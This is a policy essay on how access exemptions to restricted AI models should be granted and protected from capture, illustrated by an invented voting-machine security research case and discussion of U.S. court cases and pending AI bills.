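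People without an institution would clearly lose out, but so could those at small institutions. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application under the EU scheme in effect comes from the university, and that it needs help from lawyers, data protection staff and security specialists. A large university employs such people, but a small college may have only one overworked lawyer, so a scientist's access to AI could depend on the size of their institution's legal department.

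### Independent accreditors

An accreditor that sells neither AI models nor penetration tests has no reason to fear the applicant as a competitor. It could check a small firm once and issue a certificate that every developer accepts, so the firm wouldn't have to send the same documents to both Anthropic and OpenAI. A president would also find it harder to shut out a critic who could show the public a valid certificate.

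An accreditor's independence depends on who pays it. If applicants choose and pay the accreditor, it can attract more of them by being lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and made their work subject to repeat checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

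If developers pay instead, the accreditor has a reason to approve the customers those developers want. Either way, it will probably prefer evidence that is quick to check, such as company accounts and certificates, over the record of a talented researcher who works under a pseudonym. Fees can shut out people who earn little from their work. A developer or government can stop accepting a bad accreditor's certificates, but only after someone notices that the accreditor is bad.

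### The five granters compared

| Granter | What it knows best | What it gains by saying yes | What it gains by saying no | Whom it tends to exclude | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities and how people use it | Revenue, goodwill from large customers and officials | Less risk of scandal, weaker rivals | Small customers, and possibly competitors and critics | Rival developers by accepting the applicant; courts and regulators, within narrow limits |
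| Government agency | Foreign threats, criminal records, secret intelligence | Better national defence, grateful supporters | Less blame for misuse | Foreigners, people without contacts, possibly political opponents | Courts, legislators, inspectors and voters, if they can see the decisions |
| Professional body | Technical skill and reputation among peers | Membership fees, a larger profession | Less competition for members | Newcomers, cheaper rivals, people with unusual careers | Competition authorities, courts, a government supervisor |
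| Employer or university | Daily behaviour | More grants, more billable work | Less legal risk and paperwork | Independent researchers, staff of small institutions | The developer or regulator, by inspecting or suspending the institution |
| Independent accreditor | Documents, and whether applicants meet a standard | Fees and repeat business | A reputation for strictness | People who can't afford the fee or lack standard evidence | Developers and governments, by refusing its certificates |

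## What rules would make a scheme harder to capture or use for favours?

Every granter has some reason to approve or refuse the wrong people, so the rules have to work even when the granter would rather ignore them. These rules matter most to applicants whose work embarrasses someone powerful.

In an invented case, a county election worker tells a freelance reporter that anyone left alone with a certain voting machine for five minutes could change its totals. The manufacturer and the state's chief election official deny it. The reporter finds an independent security researcher, who buys a used machine of the same model at a surplus auction. The researcher wants an AI model to help analyse the software and write a working exploit, because the manufacturer will dismiss anything less. The election is eight weeks away.

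A granter could have a good reason to refuse, since the exploit would also help someone steal the election. It could also refuse because the official had phoned to ask it to, or because an employee didn't want the trouble, and the researcher couldn't tell which of the three reasons was the real one.

### The application under Anthropic's rules

The researcher could probably get Defense Access within days. Anthropic treats coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw to the manufacturer before publishing it) as internal use if a researcher does it independently, so it needs no extra approval. But if the reporter pays for the work, the reporter might count as a client, and work for clients needs separate approval. The reporter is less likely to qualify for Defense Access, because it is for people who regularly do security work. The two can't share an account.

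Writing the exploit would require Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. A company set up for this project would be too new to qualify through the small-firm route. It could instead offer a recent CVE credit in its own name, but the manufacturer is unlikely to help it get one.

The project might even need Specialized Access, because the Department of Homeland Security has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017. It isn't clear whether one second-hand machine on a workbench would count. It also isn't clear who could authorise the test, since the researcher owns the machine but not the software.

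Anthropic sensibly bans election interference in every tier, but a hurried reviewer could apply the ban to someone trying to prevent interference. A rejected researcher could reapply after seven days, which allows about six attempts before the election if each decision takes two days. Anthropic doesn't promise in its published procedure to explain rejections, so every attempt could fail for the same undisclosed reason.

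### The application under a government list

A freelancer and a lone researcher would struggle even to become candidates for the trusted partner list, because candidates seem to come from developers' customer lists. If a developer proposed them anyway, officials would decide under secret criteria and might ask the state election office, which would repeat that the flaw doesn't exist. The developer would learn that officials hadn't cleared the names but might not tell the applicants.

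The executive order gives the pair no right to a decision or an explanation. There is no evidence that officials have treated a real critic this way, but none of the published rules would stop them.

### When an official leans on a developer

The law gives the research some protection. The 2015 copyright exemption for security research specifically included voting machines, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith researchers with computer crimes. A state shield law might protect the reporter's source. But none of these rules requires a developer to let its model answer a question.

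Because the First Amendment binds only governments, applicants have no constitutional claim if Anthropic refuses them on its own judgment. Federal officials who strike a reporter off a list because of earlier articles are probably breaking the law, though the reporter would have to prove their motive. The case is harder when an official persuades Anthropic to refuse.

The leading case is National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing the company's violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Officials can criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't threaten a company to punish the group's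 speech.

The state election official could therefore tell Anthropic that the research is irresponsible, but couldn't threaten to cancel the state's contracts unless Anthropic cuts the researcher off. Even a clear threat might not lead to compensation. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because earlier cases hadn't clearly established that pressuring a company over something other than its own speech was unlawful. An official who pressured an AI developer might make the same argument, although this immunity doesn't prevent a judge from ordering the pressure to stop.

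Murthy v. Missouri (2024) shows how hard it is for users to get that far. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own policies and reasons for removing posts, and the users hadn't shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a platform to restrict them or that this was likely to happen again.

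Anthropic also has its own reasons to be cautious about voting machines, so the researcher would have to show that the official's call changed its decision. Anthropic would know about the call, but it has little reason to sue an official whose goodwill it needs. If its agreement is nominally voluntary, there may be no written threat, and outsiders may never learn of the request. OpenAI, by contrast, announced that the government had asked it to limit the GPT-5.6 launch.

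Courts can treat a government request as coercion, even if compliance was called voluntary, when there is evidence of pressure. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent a distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked the distributor for cooperating and mentioned possible prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued and won. The publishers had the commission's letters as evidence, but a researcher whom Anthropic turned down after a phone call from an official would have no similar record.

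### What the bills in Congress offer users

The main AI safety proposals in Congress deal with dangerous models in detail but offer very little to people who want access to a restricted model.

The most relevant provision, in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons". The Secretary could therefore block foreigners, or everyone who tests a certain kind of system, but not other users. The order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A stolen election wouldn't obviously qualify, so this power probably wouldn't affect the voting machine project.

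The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026) describes good procedural protections for developers. A developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, and Congress would receive a copy of each. The summary gives users no hearing, so people who lost access would depend on the developer to challenge the order. It also includes no process for deciding who deserves an exemption. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

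The other proposals seem to offer users even less:

- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They mention no rules about who may use the model afterwards.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", without specifying whether the due process extends to users. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, says they are still seeking advice on the text, so they could add it.
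- Anthropic's leaked draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. A judge would be a strong check on political motives. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The reported provisions don't include a right for users to apply or appeal.

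Developers and officials could adopt most of the safeguards below without waiting for Congress.

### Rules for each decision

Published criteria make favouritism harder to hide, because outsiders can compare a decision with the rule. The criteria should also list what doesn't count, such as an applicant's politics, past criticism of the granter, or a manufacturer's dislike of the research. Old versions should stay online with their dates, so people can see whether a rule changed just after a critic applied. However, dishonest applicants will prepare evidence to fit the published criteria, and honest applicants with unusual careers may not meet them.

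A function test that accepts several forms of proof helps applicants with unusual careers. The researcher could offer the receipt for the machine, earlier vulnerability reports, a test plan, and a reference from an expert with no stake in the result. Apart from proof of identity, no item should be compulsory, because whoever controls a compulsory item can block the applicant. Accepting varied proof makes forgery easier. It also slows reviews, since a reviewer can check a registry in a minute but might need an afternoon for a folder of mixed documents.

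Deadlines stop a granter from refusing people by never answering them. Anthropic publishes target times, but its published procedure sets no consequence for missing them, and a deadline needs one. Approving late applications automatically seems fine for explaining malware, but it is risky for offensive work because attackers could flood the queue with fake applications so that their real ones were approved by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that a proposed check on new models would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. A late application to write exploits should go straight to the appeal panel instead.

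Written reasons let an applicant correct a mistake. They should include the facts the granter relied on and whether any official or competitor had contacted the granter about the applicant. A record of such contact would give the applicant the kind of evidence the Murthy plaintiffs lacked. Even Anthropic, which has many lawyers, complained in June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem with Fable 5. Writing reasons takes staff time, and the reasons can help fraudsters see what to fix, though a granter can disclose a fact without revealing how it found out.

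Appeals should go to a panel whose members the granter doesn't employ and can't dismiss. Otherwise, an office that gave in to pressure would be reviewing its own decision. The panel would need to see confidential evidence, which creates another place for leaks, and it may understand the model less well than the developer does. It could order access for the lower tiers. At a higher tier, a developer might reasonably object to outsiders forcing it to provide an exploit-writing tool that it considers dangerous, so the panel could instead correct the facts and order a fresh decision by different staff.

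### One granter or two?

Adding a second granter reduces the power of any one organisation, but the effect depends on whether applicants need approval from either granter or from both. In the illustrative example of 100,000 genuine applicants and 50 malicious ones, suppose that each granter wrongly refuses 5% of genuine applicants and catches 90% of malicious ones, and that the two granters' mistakes are independent. As before, each genuine user brings a benefit of $2,000, and each malicious user causes $10 million of expected harm if the capability is very dangerous, or $1 million if it is less so.

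| | Genuine applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted, on average | Net benefit, very dangerous capability | Net benefit, less dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One granter | 5,000 | 5 | $140 million | $185 million |
| Approval from either of two | 250 | 9.5 | $105 million | $190 million |
| Approval from both | 9,750 | 0.5 | $176 million | $180 million |

In this example, requiring both approvals is best for the very dangerous capability, and accepting either is best for the less dangerous one. The real differences would be smaller, because two granters who look at the same passport and certificates tend to make the same mistakes. The table also leaves out the cost of a second review.

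If both granters must approve an exemption, a hostile official can block a critic by controlling only one of them. That risk may be worth accepting for capabilities that could be used to attack power grids, but it makes appeals and written reasons more important. If either granter can approve, a critic rejected by one can try the other, but an attacker can do the same and will look for the more careless of the two.

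### Credentials that several developers accept

A shared credential would save applicants repeated paperwork and make it harder for a developer to shut out a competitor by inventing doubts about the competitor's identity or record. But the issuer could lock someone out everywhere at once, and a thief could use the credential with every developer.

These risks are smaller if the credential certifies only facts, such as identity and past work, and each developer decides for itself whom to give access. Someone who loses access to Claude shouldn't automatically lose access to ChatGPT. Developers could still warn each other about proven misuse, as long as the user can see and dispute the warning.

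### Limits on taking access away

The reporter and the researcher are most exposed after they publish, when the manufacturer and the official know their names. If a developer can withdraw access at will, the reporter and the researcher may soften the article to protect the researcher's next project.

A developer must be able to suspend an account immediately when it sees signs of an attack. It could then explain the suspension within two days and make a final decision within two weeks, with the same right of appeal as for a refusal. Moving the useful models to a higher tier should count as withdrawing access from the people left in the lower one. When a new danger appears, the developer should be free to restrict a whole tier at once, because it is unlikely to remove thousands of users just to punish one. Under these rules, an innocent user could lose up to two weeks of work, and the developer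 would lose some flexibility.

### Statistics and outside audits

Refusal statistics can reveal patterns that no single applicant would notice. Useful figures include the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals in each tier, by type of applicant and country, as well as how long decisions took and how many approved users later misused their access. The granter should also publish how many times officials asked it to refuse or remove someone. It should merge small groups, because a table showing one refusal in a small country could identify the person. Statistics won't directly show political favouritism, because granters don't, and shouldn't, ask how applicants vote.

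Statistics also can't show whether the decisions were right. An outside auditor could read a random sample of approved and refused applications, and submit fake ones, as the GAO did to test licensing for radioactive materials. These audits would need funding and would expose private files to more people.

The July FRONTIER Act has useful rules for auditors, although its auditors would check catastrophic risks rather than fairness to users. A large developer couldn't hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also need an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, which would have to revoke the licence if the auditor lost its independence. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition between licensed auditors to reward good work, because developers would avoid those known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but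 developers may also avoid strict ones. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. But government assessors would be a poor choice for checking whether officials had abused a list, unless they worked for Congress.

### What should expire?

An expiry date can apply to a person's exemption or to the restriction itself, with different effects. If an exemption ends every year unless the granter renews it, the granter has an easy yearly chance to drop a critic. It is safer to renew exemptions automatically after a quick identity check and to require a reason for ending one.

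The restriction should expire unless the granter shows that it still prevents harm. Otherwise, exempted firms could keep an advantage long after open models had made the block pointless. A review every six months would roughly match the recent lag between closed and open models in cybersecurity. However, the people who run the tests would have to repeat their work, and a block could lapse because someone missed a date. A short automatic extension would deal with a missed date, provided the granter could use it only once.

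### What should stay secret?

Some secrecy is justified. An attacker could exploit the signals that identify fake applicants or the exact point at which a classifier reacts, and could use a list of approved accounts to choose which ones to steal. Applications may describe security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing classified intelligence about a shell company could expose the source who provided it.

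A scheme could publish its eligible groups, accepted proofs, deadlines, appeal procedure and refusal statistics without helping an attacker much. It could also name the office that makes the decision and say whether the government has a veto. Whether to publish approved users' names is a harder question. Large companies often announce their own access, but a small utility may not want criminals to know which of its accounts are worth stealing. The granter could keep names confidential by default and let approved users disclose their own.

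The July FRONTIER Act has a good rule for borderline details. A developer could remove sensitive material from a public audit report, but would have to describe the kind of material removed and justify each removal. The White House could publish its seven-page framework in the same way. The bill is less helpful on access to records, because it would exempt audit material from the Freedom of Information Act once officials receive it. Protect Democracy used that law to obtain the index of the White House's messages to developers.

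### The voting machine under better rules

With these safeguards, the researcher gets the lower tier in two days and starts analysing the software. The researcher's application to write an exploit includes the receipt, a plan to keep the machine off any network, past vulnerability reports and a reference from a professor with no ties to the manufacturer. The reporter doesn't need a separate exemption, but supplies published work and a letter from an editor to help show the project's purpose. Nobody asks the manufacturer for permission. When the election official calls the developer to object, the developer records the call and gives the researcher a chance to reply.

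Two weeks later the developer refuses because the application doesn't show who else can get to the machine. The researcher moves it to a locked university laboratory and appeals, and the panel has a week to decide. If the panel sides with the researcher and the developer then approves the application, the pair have about a month left before the election. Their exemption would cover exploit work on this one model of machine, and the manufacturer would get the results before the public.

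The panel could still reasonably side with the developer, because a working exploit for a voting machine is dangerous just before an election, even if it is kept in a locked room. In that case the reporter could publish the researcher's analysis and the written refusal, and report that the official had called.
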